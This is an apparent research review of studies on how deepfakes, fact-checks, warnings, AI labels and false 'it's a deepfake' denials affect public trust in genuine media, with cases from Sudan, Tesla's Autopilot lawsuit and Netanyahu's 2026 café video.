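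Practice with deepfakes doesn't necessarily help people identify them. In *Deepfakes and scientific knowledge dissemination* (2023), teachers, school principals, middle-school pupils and university students were 13 to 47 percentage points less likely to judge a video correctly if it was the third or fourth they had watched. American adults showed no such pattern. Exposure may have reduced the other groups' ability to tell true from false, which the headline experiments did not find. But tiredness could also explain the decline, and it is hard to see why exposure would confuse these groups but not American adults.

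In a war, people's doubts about recordings may depend more on their loyalties than on the recordings themselves. *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?* (Twomey, Ching and colleagues, 2023) analysed tweets about deepfakes during Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2025) did something similar for Sudan's civil war. Mohamed classified the most-liked comments under a post containing a fake voice recording of the army's commander. Of 106 comments, 82.1% expressed distrust, but that doesn't mean most commenters had detected the fake. Of the reasons people gave, 37% concerned the person who had posted it and only 10.3% concerned AI. Some commenters accepted the fake recording as real and objected only to what the post said about it.

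When a Sudanese politician claimed that an authentic recording was AI-generated, 91.4% of 105 comments rejected the claim, often because commenters already distrusted the politician. People who write well-liked comments are not a representative sample of the public, and the study did not vary their earlier exposure to deepfakes. But commenters argued mainly about the source, and most experiments hide or standardise the source, so they may miss its effect on what people believe.

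### What changes and what does not

The results look less contradictory once they are arranged by what the researchers measured.

| Outcome | What people saw | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt about later real videos | Disclosed AI videos (100 people) | Human-made videos | More doubt |
| Belief in real photographs | AI images, some labelled (877 people) | The same images, none labelled | Slightly more belief |
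| Telling true headlines from false | Up to 83% false headlines (2,735 people) | Fewer false headlines | No change |
| Telling truths from lies | Retouched speakers and avatars (2,000 people) | Unaltered video | No change |
| Trust in the news | Up to 83% false headlines (2,735 people) | Fewer false headlines | Lower |
| Credibility of audio-visual media | A deepfake, then the reveal (951 people) | Real media | Lower |
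| Trust in news on social media | A deepfake without the reveal (2,005 people) | The same deepfake with the reveal | Almost no overall difference |

The evidence indicates that people report less trust in media as a category when they have just learned they were fooled or have just read many false headlines. It doesn't yet show that seeing fakes makes people reject true content. The small study of disclosed AI videos suggests this effect, but the much larger study of headlines didn't find it. There is also no good evidence that exposure ruins people's ability to tell true from false.

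Trust in institutions outside the media has received very little attention. An exception is *False failures, real distrust*, in which Ahmed, Masood and colleagues (2025) examined how a deepfake of an infrastructure failure affects trust in government. Judging by the title, they think it lowers trust. Such an effect would matter to any government, but it is probably ordinary persuasion, because someone who believes that public infrastructure has failed has a reason to think worse of whoever was in charge of it. To show an attack on trust in the stricter sense, a study would need to find that viewers who know the failure never happened still trust the government's own footage or announcements less. These experiments also don't test trust in election offices, courts or inspectors.

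### Why the experiments might mislead

Participants in these studies can't skip what they are shown. Altay and colleagues call their own design "forced exposure", and even their mildest group saw far more false news than most people normally do. Outside a study, people can scroll past a suspicious clip or stick to a broadcaster they trust, so the effects should be smaller. Surveys avoid this problem by asking people what they have already seen. *Navigating the maze* (Ahmed, 2023), a US survey, found that people who reported more exposure to deepfakes were also more sceptical of news on social media. But sceptical people may notice more deepfakes, or call more videos deepfakes, so the causation could run either way.

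Demand effects, the tendency of participants to work out what researchers expect and provide it, push results toward more doubt. A person who has watched several AI videos and is then asked whether the next one is authentic can easily guess the point of the study. So can someone who has just heard "that was a deepfake" and must rate the credibility of video again. A control group that answers the same questions, like the one in the German reveal experiment, removes part of the problem by showing that answering twice doesn't in itself lower the ratings, but the reveal still hints at what the researchers expect. Researchers could ask about trust in a separate survey some days later, or observe whether people open a real news video when they have the choice.

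The fakes used in these studies also make the results hard to interpret. According to the review of 22 studies, some of the deepfakes were of quite poor quality, and only four of the 20 experimental studies reported checking how believable their fakes were. Five of the studies used clips from the same art installation. It isn't clear which way poor quality biases the results. A crude fake may reassure viewers that they can spot fakes, in which case better ones would cause more doubt. Miotto and colleagues' finding about highly plausible deepfakes and the strong reaction to realistic AI videos in 2026 both fit this idea. But a crude fake also draws attention to fakery, and a perfect one won't change anyone's view of video unless someone exposes it.

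The review found that none of the 22 studies had followed people over a longer period. A later report, PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations*, comes closest. It describes an experiment in which researchers questioned more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands three times within one week in 2021. The deepfakes damaged the reputations of the politicians they showed, even though most viewers found the videos hard to believe. Most of the damage had faded by the end of the week. If general doubt fades as quickly, a single fake will do little lasting damage to trust in real content.

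However, most people now see fakes repeatedly. Someone who watches new AI videos every day doesn't get a week without them for the doubt to fade. Future experiments will also be harder to interpret, because the control group will have been watching AI videos at home. If doubt has already risen in both groups, showing one of them a few more fakes in the laboratory will make little difference, and researchers could miss a real effect. To detect the overall rise in doubt, they would have to ask the same people about the same kinds of real footage year after year, and even then it would be hard to prove that deepfakes caused it.

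## Do fact-checks, warnings and labels lower trust in true content?

People also hear about fakes from fact-checkers, teachers and platforms trying to protect them. If these efforts make people doubt true content as well, they help attackers who want to destroy trust. Researchers use the term spillover for the effect of a fact-check, warning or label on content it was not about. Spillover onto true content does occur in experiments, but it depends heavily on the kind of message. General warnings that fakes are everywhere have caused the most doubt about true content, while fact-checks of particular claims have caused fairly little.

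### Fact-checks

The broadest comparison comes from Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*. In late 2022 they ran the same experiment with 6,127 participants across the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. They randomly assigned each person to a control group or to see one of six kinds of message, shown as two posts on a mock Facebook page.

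Two kinds of message were fact-checks, one focused on who had made the false claim and the other on the claim itself. Another two gave media literacy tips, on spotting either misinformation or partisan bias. The last two were news coverage of misinformation, with or without the context that misinformation is not widespread. Everyone then rated the accuracy of three true statements and two invented false ones, from 1 ("not at all accurate") to 4 ("very accurate"). The table shows the statistically significant drops in average ratings compared with the control group.

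| Message | False claims, US | True claims, US | False claims, Poland | True claims, Poland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-check that names the culprit | −0.35 | −0.11 | −0.21 | no clear effect |
| Fact-check of the claim alone | −0.37 | no clear effect | −0.29 | −0.16 |
| Tips on spotting misinformation | −0.14 | no clear effect | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Tips on spotting bias | no clear effect | −0.10 | no clear effect | −0.16 |
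| News coverage without context | −0.14 | −0.13 | no clear effect | −0.13 |
| News coverage with context | −0.27 | −0.13 | no clear effect | −0.14 |

In the United States, the fact-check that named the culprit lowered belief in false claims by about three times as much as belief in true ones. Belief in true claims fell by 0.11, which is equivalent to about one rating in nine moving down one step.

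The paper's title leaves out most of the results in its tables, and its abstract makes the stronger claim that all the interventions reduced belief in false information. But across six messages in three countries, belief in false claims fell significantly in only 7 of 18 comparisons, and belief in true claims fell significantly in 8. No message had a significant effect on either in Hong Kong, though the estimates mostly pointed the same way, perhaps partly because the sample there was younger than the other two.

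Only the two fact-checks improved discernment, and only in the United States. In Poland, news coverage without context made discernment worse. Most of the messages did not change trust in any of the seven institutions the researchers asked about, which included journalists, scientists and the government. When the researchers questioned the American participants again a week later, the effects on both true and false claims had vanished. The Polish figures need some caution because the paper reports standard deviations too large for a four-point scale with those averages.

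The researchers designed three of the messages, including the fact-check of the claim alone, to cause less spillover than current practice. That fact-check seemed to succeed in the United States, but in Poland it was the one message that lowered belief in true claims. Direct comparisons between the old and new versions showed almost no significant differences, so the experiment doesn't show which kind of fact-check causes less spillover.

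In another experiment, a fact-check did not measurably lower trust in true news. For *Can Fighting Misinformation Have a Negative Spillover Effect* (2023), van der Meer and colleagues had 1,305 Americans read an article and then rate the credibility of four true news headlines from 0 to 100. Some people read a false article that either denied that humans cause climate change or claimed that a small elite controls the media. They gave the headlines lower ratings than a control group that had read about the restoration of a painting. People who read a fact-check after the same false article did not rate the headlines measurably lower than the control group did. The fact-check therefore probably undid some of the false article's effect.

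That experiment is weaker evidence about general suspicion than it first appears, because the false articles' effect came mainly from the half of participants who rated only headlines about climate change. Anyone in that half who believed the false article had a specific reason to reject those headlines.

### General warnings

Some of van der Meer and colleagues' participants read an article warning that misinformation is spreading fast, and they too rated the true headlines as less credible than the control group did. The researchers explain this with truth-default theory, which holds that people assume others are honest until something triggers suspicion. A general warning can trigger suspicion without telling readers which claims to doubt. A fact-check may trigger less suspicion because it identifies a particular claim.

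The best evidence for this explanation comes from an experiment in which *Real Solutions for Fake News* (Clayton, Blair and colleagues, 2020) tested both general warnings and specific tags. People saw headlines with or without a general warning about misleading articles. The false headlines had no tag, a "Disputed" tag like the one Facebook first used, or a "Rated false" tag. Both tags modestly lowered belief in the headlines that carried them, and "Rated false" worked better. Neither tag changed belief in other headlines, true or false, but the general warning lowered belief in true headlines.

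A warning can have a much larger effect if it appears right next to genuine content. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) tested a warning, placed above political videos, that computers can now convincingly make people appear to say things they never said. In the first of two experiments, an actor played a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. The 1,396 participants saw either the real recording or a deepfake of it, with or without the warning. On a seven-point scale, the warning raised belief that the video was fake by 0.50 points for the deepfake and by 0.73 points for the real recording, so it did not help participants tell the two apart.

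The second experiment used a real clip from 2002 in which Mitt Romney promised to protect a woman's right to choose. All 1,925 participants in the analysis knew that Romney was a Republican, so the clip was likely to surprise them. The warning raised the share who agreed that the clip was a deepfake from 24% to 35%. It also cut the share who correctly accepted that Romney had at some point supported access to abortion by 14 percentage points.

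Viewers could reasonably take the warning as a label calling the video below it fake, because people don't usually put a notice above something unrelated. Ternovski and colleagues point out that the warning didn't state this. A news report about deepfakes seen the day before would probably affect viewers' judgment of a real clip less. The experiments also date from 2020, when many viewers had little experience of deepfakes, and a warning may add less to the suspicions of someone who sees AI videos every week.

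### Teaching people to spot fakes

Media literacy teachers hope to make people more skilled, not just more suspicious, but some media literacy material is closer to a warning. *Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) tested a two-minute video on how people can use the AI tools ChatGPT and Midjourney to create political disinformation. Of the 897 Canadians in the study, some watched this video, some watched a similar one about making art with the same tools, and some watched no video. Everyone then judged whether the events in eight news items, four real and four AI-made, had happened.

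People shown the disinformation video had 16% higher odds of calling an item fake, with no sign that the effect was limited to the fakes. Someone who would otherwise have called half of the items fake would call about 54% of them fake. Their score on d′, which measures how well people tell true from false, was 0.14, compared with 0.12 for people who weren't shown the video, so both groups were barely better than chance.

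Even this small effect is uncertain. Each person gave eight answers, and the analysis treated the roughly 7,200 answers as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. When Tulin and colleagues instead calculated one response-bias score per person, the groups did not differ significantly. The video gave no advice on recognising fakes, so it is not surprising that people didn't get better at it.

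Practical tips do better, but they can still lower trust in accurate news. Facebook, for instance, has promoted short lists of tips for spotting false news. *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism* cites evidence that such tips improve discernment of political news, with effects lasting several weeks. But when researchers tested media literacy tips on cancer news, people became more sceptical of both accurate and inaccurate stories. Tulin and colleagues similarly note that in earlier research by Guess and colleagues, discernment improved because belief in real news fell less than belief in fake news.

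*Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) is the most detailed comparison of methods for teaching people to spot AI images. It tested written tips on common errors in AI images, the same tips with example pictures, a game in which players click on the errors, practice with feedback, and a paragraph on how image generators work. The 1,112 American participants then each judged ten AI images and five real ones. The tips with pictures raised the share of fakes that people caught from 61% to 74%, and the written tips raised it to 69%. The other three methods had no clear effect.

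Geissler and colleagues conclude that their methods work "while maintaining trust in real images", but their own test doesn't support this. They had planned to treat a method as harmless only if its effect on real images was clearly within five percentage points of zero, and none of the five methods met that standard. With the picture tips, acceptance of real images fell from 84% to 80%. The confidence interval for the change ran from a gain of about 1 point to a loss of about 9, so it is unclear how much, if at all, the tips reduced trust in real images.

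They then ran a preregistered second study with 561 participants after exclusions. The table shows its results for the three methods that helped people catch fakes. The values of d′ and c are rough because they come from group averages instead of each person's answers. A higher c means a stronger tendency to answer "fake".

| Method | Fakes caught | Real images accepted | d′ (skill) | c (bias) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
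| None (control) | 68% | 83% | 1.45 | −0.24 |
| Written tips | 80% | 78% | 1.59 | +0.04 |
| Tips with pictures | 81% | 83% | 1.84 | −0.04 |
| Game | 78% | 75% | 1.43 | +0.05 |

People who played the game caught 9 percentage points more fakes, but apparently only because they became more suspicious, since their skill at telling real images from fakes (d′) hardly changed. They also rejected more real images, a statistically significant difference. The tips with pictures made people more suspicious too, but also improved their skill enough that they accepted as many real images as the control group. A rise in suspicion (c) therefore doesn't always mean that people reject more true content.

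The difference between the two studies matters a lot for anyone deciding whether to use the picture tips. If someone sees 1,000 images, 950 of them real, the first study's averages imply that the tips would help them catch 6 or 7 more fakes but would also lead them to reject 38 more real images. The second study's averages imply that they would catch 6 more fakes and reject only 2 more real images. Each participant judged only five real images at a time, so settling the question would take a much larger sample.

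Psychological inoculation, or prebunking, often uses a game or a short video to teach people about manipulation techniques. *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 33 such experiments with 37,025 participants. Both games and videos improved people's ability to tell reliable from unreliable news, and neither increased response bias. This is the best evidence that teaching can work without making people more suspicious in general.

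The result conflicts with the earlier reanalysis of the game *Bad News*, which found more suspicion and hardly any gain in skill. Simchon and colleagues had far more data, so their average deserves more weight, though some individual games could still do harm. Two of the researchers, Stephan Lewandowsky and Sander van der Linden, have also long promoted inoculation, so confirmation by others would help. Pfänder and Altay (2025) presented early work on a wider meta-analysis of labels, tips and other methods in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*. They had collected raw data from 13 experiments and concluded that it was not yet clear whether these methods make people better judges or just more sceptical.

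### Labels

Unlike a general warning, a label applies to one item, but it can also affect how readers judge posts without labels. If a platform labels some false posts, readers may assume that unlabelled posts have passed a check. Pennycook and colleagues call this the implied truth effect.

It is partly reasonable for readers to trust unlabelled posts more when a platform labels false ones. Suppose a feed contains 95 true posts and 5 false ones, and the platform labels 3 of the false ones. An unlabelled post then has a 98% chance of being true, compared with 95% for any post before the labels. Readers who trust unlabelled posts slightly more are right about all but the two false posts the platform missed. If half of the 100 posts were false and the platform labelled the same proportion of them, the chance that an unlabelled post is true would rise from 50% to 71%. Experiments in which half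 of the items are false could therefore produce a larger implied truth effect than an ordinary feed would.

Labels for AI content add another problem because they show whether an image is AI-generated, not whether the claim beside it is true. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union to judge the claims in news posts. Some claims were true and some false, and each came with a photograph or an AI image. One group saw no labels, another saw an "AI-Generated" label on every AI image, and a third saw faulty labelling, with the label missing from some AI images and added to some photographs.

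| Type of post | Effect of having labels in the feed |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI image | Less belief |
| True claim, AI image | Less belief |
| False claim, photograph | More belief |
| True claim, photograph | No clear effect |

People seem to have taken a label as a sign that a claim was false and its absence as a sign that the claim was true. When false claims came with AI images, labels slightly raised the rate at which people correctly rejected them, from 82.1% to 84.9%. Overall, though, labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones (d′ of 0.41 compared with 0.47), a difference that was only just significant. About three-quarters of the people who saw the labels still wanted them on real social media.

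Labels made people more suspicious of some posts and less suspicious of others. These side effects cancelled out, so the average response bias was the same with and without labels.

These side effects could help attackers in two ways. False claims with old photographs are still one of the most common kinds of visual misinformation, and they gain credibility when AI images nearby carry labels. So do AI fakes whose makers have evaded the labelling system. People believed more of the false claims with AI images when the labels were faulty than when they were complete. The experiment with German Instagram users likewise found slightly more belief in unlabelled images.

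That people believe true claims less when they carry AI images matters less for now, because news agencies rarely illustrate reports with realistic AI images. Höltervennhoff and colleagues had to create such posts by rewriting the captions of fakes. Wrong labels, like the mistaken reports from Google's watermark detector, are a greater danger to genuine news.

AI labels on text can also mislead. Höltervennhoff and colleagues describe an experiment by Altay and Gilardi in which an AI label made people believe headlines less, even when the headline was true or a human had written it. Readers assumed that AI had written the whole article. But Altay and Gilardi found no increase in belief in unlabelled headlines, so the implied truth effect may be weaker for text than for pictures.

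A label can also fail to stop people from relying on fake content. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, ran three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. Everyone watched a deepfake of a person who appeared to confess to a crime or a moral offence. The video in the first two experiments was a one-minute clip of a fictional local politician talking over a glass of wine in a bar (Clark and Lewandowsky, supplement to *Seeing is Believing*). Some participants first read a warning that the video was a deepfake. Most of them still relied on what the person said in the video when asked about the person's guilt, including people who said they believed the warning.

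This doesn't prove that most people would hold a known fake against a real politician. The participants were judging the guilt of someone they had never heard of, and some may have treated the video as part of the exercise. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule out such explanations. But other evidence is consistent with their result. In the experiment on politicians' reputations that Petrova (2026) described for PsyPost, fact-checks did not undo all the damage. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* examined a deepfake in which a witness accuses someone of a crime, and found that giving people further reasons to doubt the witness did not make the warning more effective.

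A labeled fake may still persuade people to some extent, while the label also lowers trust in true content. Platforms therefore can't assume that accepting this loss of trust will protect people from fakes.

### When more doubt is a mistake

People who become more sceptical of true content are not always making a worse judgement overall. They may have been too trusting before. Signal detection theory gives the best threshold for a reader who can't become any more skilled:

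best c = (1/d′) × ln[(share of false items × harm from accepting one) / (share of true items × harm from rejecting one)]

As in the earlier 2,000-item example, the answer depends on the mix of items and how much harm each kind of mistake does. The table uses a d′ of 1.1, which is about the skill of the reader in that example. That reader's c was −0.29.

| Share of items that are true | Best c if a false item does as much harm as a lost true one | If it does 10 times as much | If it does 50 times as much |
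|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | −2.68 | −0.58 | +0.88 |
| 67% | −0.63 | +1.46 | +2.93 |
| 50% | 0 | +2.09 | +3.56 |

For that reader, more doubt is a correction if the best c is above −0.29 and a mistake if it is below. In a feed where 95% of items are true, the best c is above −0.29 only if accepting a false post does more than about 14 times as much harm as losing a true one. So more doubt would be a mistake for a feed of ordinary news and celebrity gossip, but it might be a correction for posts about where to vote or which medicine to take. It would also be a correction on a channel where half of the posts are false, unless losing a true post did more harm than accepting a false one.

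General warnings raise suspicion of the evening news as well as of anonymous channels, although only the latter may deserve it. The viewers who came to doubt the Romney clip were mistaken, since political deepfakes were fairly uncommon in 2020.

The same reasoning applies to the experiments. Geissler and colleagues showed people twice as many fakes as real images, so a participant who guessed this ratio had good reason to lean toward "fake". In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' study, half of the claims were false, so the best c is zero if both kinds of mistake do equal harm. Participants averaged +0.47, so they were too suspicious even for that test and would be far too suspicious for most people's news.

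### Designs that cost less

If a warning does harm by making people suspicious of everything, a more specific one should do less. A "Rated false" tag on one headline has a better record than a notice that misleading articles are common, and a fact-check of a forged ballot video is likely to be safer than an article about how common forgeries are. But fact-checkers can only deal with the falsehoods they find. Teaching people to spot falsehoods themselves can cover the rest, and the evidence favours showing them examples of what to look for over telling them how advanced the technology has become.

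Adding context to warnings about misinformation has had mixed results. In van der Meer and colleagues' experiment, some people read that misinformation can be serious but makes up a relatively small part of what people see. They rated true headlines about the same as the control group, and higher than people who had read the warning. Hoes and colleagues added similar context to news coverage, but the coverage still lowered belief in true claims about as much as coverage without context. Many participants may have missed the reassurance, because the coverage gave no figure for how rare misinformation is and more than a third of all participants failed a question about what they had just read.

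Educators could also try to raise belief in reliable news directly. If 1,900 of 2,000 news items are true, persuading people to accept one percentage point more of the true items prevents 19 mistakes, while reducing their acceptance of the false items by one point prevents only 1. A simulation by Acerbi, Altay and Mercier, cited by van der Meer and colleagues, supports this reasoning. Pfänder and Altay also concluded from their meta-analysis of news judgements that there is more room to increase acceptance of true news than to reduce acceptance of false news. Tulin and colleagues describe tips that take this approach by reassuring readers that most news stories are reliable.

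Hoes and colleagues' tips on spotting bias were meant to help people recognise balanced news outlets, but they lowered belief in true claims in the United States and Poland. Simply telling people to trust the news could also do harm, by making them accept more false stories or trust outlets that don't deserve it.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues recommend that platforms explain that an AI label does not indicate whether a claim is true. They also suggest marking authentic content, as YouTube does when signed records confirm that a camera captured a video. Neither idea has much evidence behind it yet, and marks on authentic videos, like content credentials, cast doubt on genuine footage that lacks them.

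## Does calling real evidence fake work?

If warnings and labels make people doubt true content, they also help anyone caught on a genuine recording. In *Deep Fakes*, the law professors Chesney and Citron (2018) called this benefit the liar's dividend. People who know that computers can forge video have some reason to take a politician seriously when he calls a real video a forgery, so deepfakes can help liars who never make one. The journal version of *Deep Fakes* adds that the dividend grows "in proportion to success in educating the public" about the danger. This fits the earlier arithmetic about the bribery video. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) turns that arithmetic into a measure of how easily a politician can deny a genuine recording.

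*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports the first experiments on this question and distinguishes two ways a false denial might work. The first is by spreading uncertainty about what is real. When photographs showed police violence in Catalonia in 2017, Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, replied that he had seen fake photos dating back to 2012 and asked people to be patient. The second is by rallying supporters against an accuser. Jim Fouts, an American mayor, called recordings of himself insulting women and Black people "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed them, and said his opponents had released them to hijack a Martin Luther King Day ceremony. Dastis's answer is a small attack on trust in photographs, while Fouts's is closer to the conspiracy story in Szeidl and Szucs's model because it gives supporters someone to blame.

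### Scandals in text and on video

Schiff and colleagues ran five online experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had said something offensive. Some participants then read an invented statement in which the politician called the story false or the video a deepfake. In one version, the politician also stressed how hard it is to know what is true these days, and in another, the politician blamed political opponents. In four of the experiments, a comparison group got no response from the politician. Everyone then said how willing they would be to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

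The table shows how much each denial raised this combined measure of support compared with silence, in standard deviations.

| Scandal | Denial that stresses uncertainty | Denial that blames opponents |
|---|---|---|
| In text (four experiments combined) | +0.17 | +0.21 |
| On video (February 2021) | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| On video (November 2022) | no clear effect | +0.14 |

In the first experiment, 44% of people who read about a politician's scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician. A denial of either kind cut that to 32–34%. These are fairly large effects for one short statement, but they don't mean that a tenth of the voters changed sides. *Supporting Material for "The Liar's Dividend"* gives the full spread of answers, and the next table groups the answers from the last experiment, which used only text.

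| Participants | No response | Denial that stresses uncertainty | Denial that blames opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politician's own party | 32% against, 31% for | 18% against, 40% for | 21% against, 49% for |
| Independents | 53% against, 16% for | 35% against, 21% for | 32% against, 20% for |
| Other party | 60% against, 23% for | 58% against, 17% for | 48% against, 23% for |

Each figure comes from roughly 235 to 460 people, so small differences mean little. The denials clearly increased support only among voters in the politician's own party. Independents mostly moved from opposing the politician to having no view, and voters of the other party became no more willing to support the politician. That can still be enough for a politician who mainly worries about losing their own party's voters after a scandal.

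The researchers had expected talk of uncertainty to work best on independents and blame to work best on the politician's own party, but the effects were much broader. They had also expected denials to work by making people doubt the scandal, but the evidence for this is mixed. In three experiments, they used a vaguely worded question and found no change in belief. In the last one, they asked whether the politician "really said" the words, and agreement fell from 44% after silence to 36% after talk of uncertainty and 35% after blame. So the two routes are easier to tell apart in politicians' speeches than in voters' reactions. Even when nobody had denied the true report, fewer than half of the readers accepted it.

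Denials did little against video. Schiff and colleagues think this is because people find video harder to dismiss, which is plausible, but the comparison has some flaws. In the text version the politician only denied a story, whereas in the video version the politician made the bigger claim that somebody had built a deepfake. Some participants may also have seen the clips before, and familiar material tends to seem truer.

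Denials succeeded against video only once, in the later experiment, after awareness of deepfakes had grown. In February 2021, 22% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, compared with 8% in November 2022. Chesney and Citron would expect this greater awareness to make denials work better. However, the later experiment also took place just after the midterm elections, when people may have been readier to rally behind their party, and it recruited participants from a different survey platform. Among voters of the other party, a denial that blamed opponents worked better on people who knew less about deepfakes, which is the opposite of what Chesney and Citron would expect.

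The finding that politicians gain little by calling real video fake is now four years old. In 2022 few people had seen an AI-generated video that could pass for real, but many now see them every day. The claim is much less far-fetched in 2026, so these null results offer little reassurance.

### What a fact-check takes away

In the second experiment, Schiff and colleagues followed some denials with a short statement from a non-partisan fact-checking organisation saying it had found evidence that the politician did make the comments. A denial alone raised support for the politician by 0.077 standard deviations compared with silence. When the fact-check followed the denial, support was 0.012 standard deviations lower than after silence, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

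This is encouraging, but the gain was only borderline significant in that experiment, so the fact-check had little to remove. The fact-check was also tested under ideal conditions. Everyone in the group saw it, the politicians had left office, and none of them responded to it. Outside an experiment, many voters who hear a denial never see the correction. When the researchers offered links about spotting fakes at the end, fewer than 2% of participants clicked on them.

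A politician who lied and got caught did not do measurably worse than if they had said nothing. If that holds more widely, fact-checks do little to deter false denials, because a false denial helps the politician when the fact-check comes late or reaches few people and does them little harm otherwise. A politician who is caught repeatedly might lose credibility, but these experiments tested only one denial at a time.

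### Denial compared with apology

The third experiment compared three responses a politician can give: an apology, a plain denial that didn't mention misinformation, and a denial that stressed uncertainty. The denial that stressed uncertainty produced 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology. The plain denial did not clearly beat the apology, but the two denials also did not differ significantly.

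Nobody has therefore shown that calling evidence fake works better than a plain denial such as "I never said that". Part of what people call the liar's dividend may be the ordinary benefit of lying, which existed long before deepfakes. Alternatively, plain denials may also work better than they used to, because voters now think of fakes without prompting. An experiment that compares only present-day denials can't distinguish between these explanations.

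A newer experiment found a much larger gain, and found it for video. In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel showed people in early 2024 a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring their words. Participants had to imagine finding the clip on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. They then read an invented statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised. The final sample had only 182 people, mostly students, recruited in Germany.

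| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | After a deepfake claim | After an apology |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership ability, politician A | 4.39 | 2.97 |
| Leadership ability, politician B | 4.07 | 3.01 |
| Video seems manipulated, politician A | 5.21 | 4.09 |
| Video seems manipulated, politician B | 4.12 | 3.32 |

The gap in leadership ratings is about 1.2 points, which is very large for research of this kind. But an apology is a weak comparison because it admits guilt. Viewers who saw a slurred speech might have wondered about illness, tiredness or a bad recording, and the apology confirmed the accusation. The gap therefore includes any damage from the confession as well as any benefit from the lie.

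A comparison group that saw no response from the politicians would separate the effect of the deepfake claim from that of the apology. If that group rated the politicians at 3.0 on average, the apology had no effect and the deepfake claim raised ratings by the full 1.2 points. If it rated them at 4.2, the claim had no effect, and if it rated them at 4.6, the claim lowered ratings, though by less than the apology did. The published figures fit all three possibilities. Grohmann and colleagues chose the apology because it was the customary response to video evidence before deepfakes, and they suggest adding a no-response group in future studies.

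In the study's own analysis, only about 0.20 points of the 1.22-point total effect came through viewers' suspicion that the video was manipulated. The other 1.01 points must have another source, and the confession is an obvious candidate. Even the 0.20 is uncertain, since people who liked a politician more may have been more willing to call the video fake.

After the deepfake claim, viewers of politician A's real video leaned toward thinking it was manipulated. However, they were close to undecided even after the politician had apologised for what the video showed. Many of them seem to have been suspicious of the clip to begin with.

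An earlier Dutch experiment included the missing comparison, although the accuser was not the person in the video. In *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, Hameleers and Marquart (2023) showed 788 people an authentic clip of Frans Timmermans, then a European Commission official, talking about climate policy. Some participants then read a fabricated fact-check that either called the clip a deepfake or said it contained inaccurate claims, while a control group read nothing. Both accusations made the clip less credible, and the effect was still there three days later. In a pretest with 108 people, the clip scored 4.37 out of 7 without an accusation, 3.84 after the claim of inaccuracy and 3.78 after the deepfake claim.

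Participants found the deepfake accusation less believable than the milder one, but it made them doubt the video just as much. An accuser may therefore be able to cast doubt on a video without being very convincing. The accusations did not change anyone's support for the climate policy, so people doubted the video without abandoning the views it expressed.

The size of the effect is uncertain because two groups gave significantly different ratings before they had seen any different material. The experiment also couldn't measure a liar's dividend in the usual sense, since Timmermans had no scandal to escape. But it does show that a false deepfake claim can make real footage less credible than it would be with no claim at all, which the comparison with an apology can't establish.

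### Elon Musk's recorded statements

Tesla's lawyers made the best-known attempt to use such a claim in court. The family of Walter Huang, an engineer who died in a Tesla in 2018, sued the company, blaming its driver-assistance system, Autopilot. They wanted to use recordings of Elon Musk praising Autopilot as evidence. Tesla said it couldn't authenticate the recordings and refused to rule out that some were deepfakes (Nayak and O'Kane, 2023, *Elon Musk's lawyers argue recordings of him touting Tesla Autopilot safety could be deepfakes*).

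The judge, Evette Pennypacker, found Tesla's argument "deeply troubling". She wrote that it would let famous people say what they liked in public and then hide behind the possibility of a deepfake. She ordered Musk to testify under oath, for up to three hours by video link, about which recordings really showed him. Some of the clips came from an interview with a CBS journalist and a TED talk, so other people had witnessed what he said. Tesla's lawyer then told the court that the company hadn't meant to suggest the videos were deepfakes, and had raised the issue only because such things exist.

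The argument failed to keep Musk's words out of court, and Michigan Public (2023) reported that courts in general were not accepting such claims at the time. But it did take up time. The family's lawyer complained that the exchanges over Musk's statements had been "very consuming", yet the judge declined to punish Tesla for how it had handled requests for evidence. Unlike voters, a court can make the person in the video answer under oath. A less wealthy family might have given up before getting that far.

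### Benjamin Netanyahu's fingers

In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, tried to prove that a video of himself was real. He had given a press conference on 12 March, and a blurry still from it seemed to show six fingers on one hand. Some social media users concluded that AI had made the video and that Netanyahu must be dead. TPS-IL's *Netanyahu Takes a Coffee Break to Swipe at Online Death Claims* (2026) traces the death rumours to pro-Iran accounts. The next day, Tuquero's *No, Netanyahu didn't have six fingers during his press conference* (2026) showed that both hands had five fingers.

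Netanyahu then posted a video from a café near Jerusalem, ordering a coffee and holding up both hands so viewers could count his fingers. According to Chowdhury's *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* (2026), this made things worse. Users found new "glitches", and the chatbot Grok told people the clip was a deepfake, according to IBTimes UK's *'Proof-Of-Life' Or Deepfake?* (2026). One detection tool's rating of "96.9% AI", reported in Vlachakis's *«Είναι AI»* (2026), gave anyone who wanted to doubt the video a precise number to quote.

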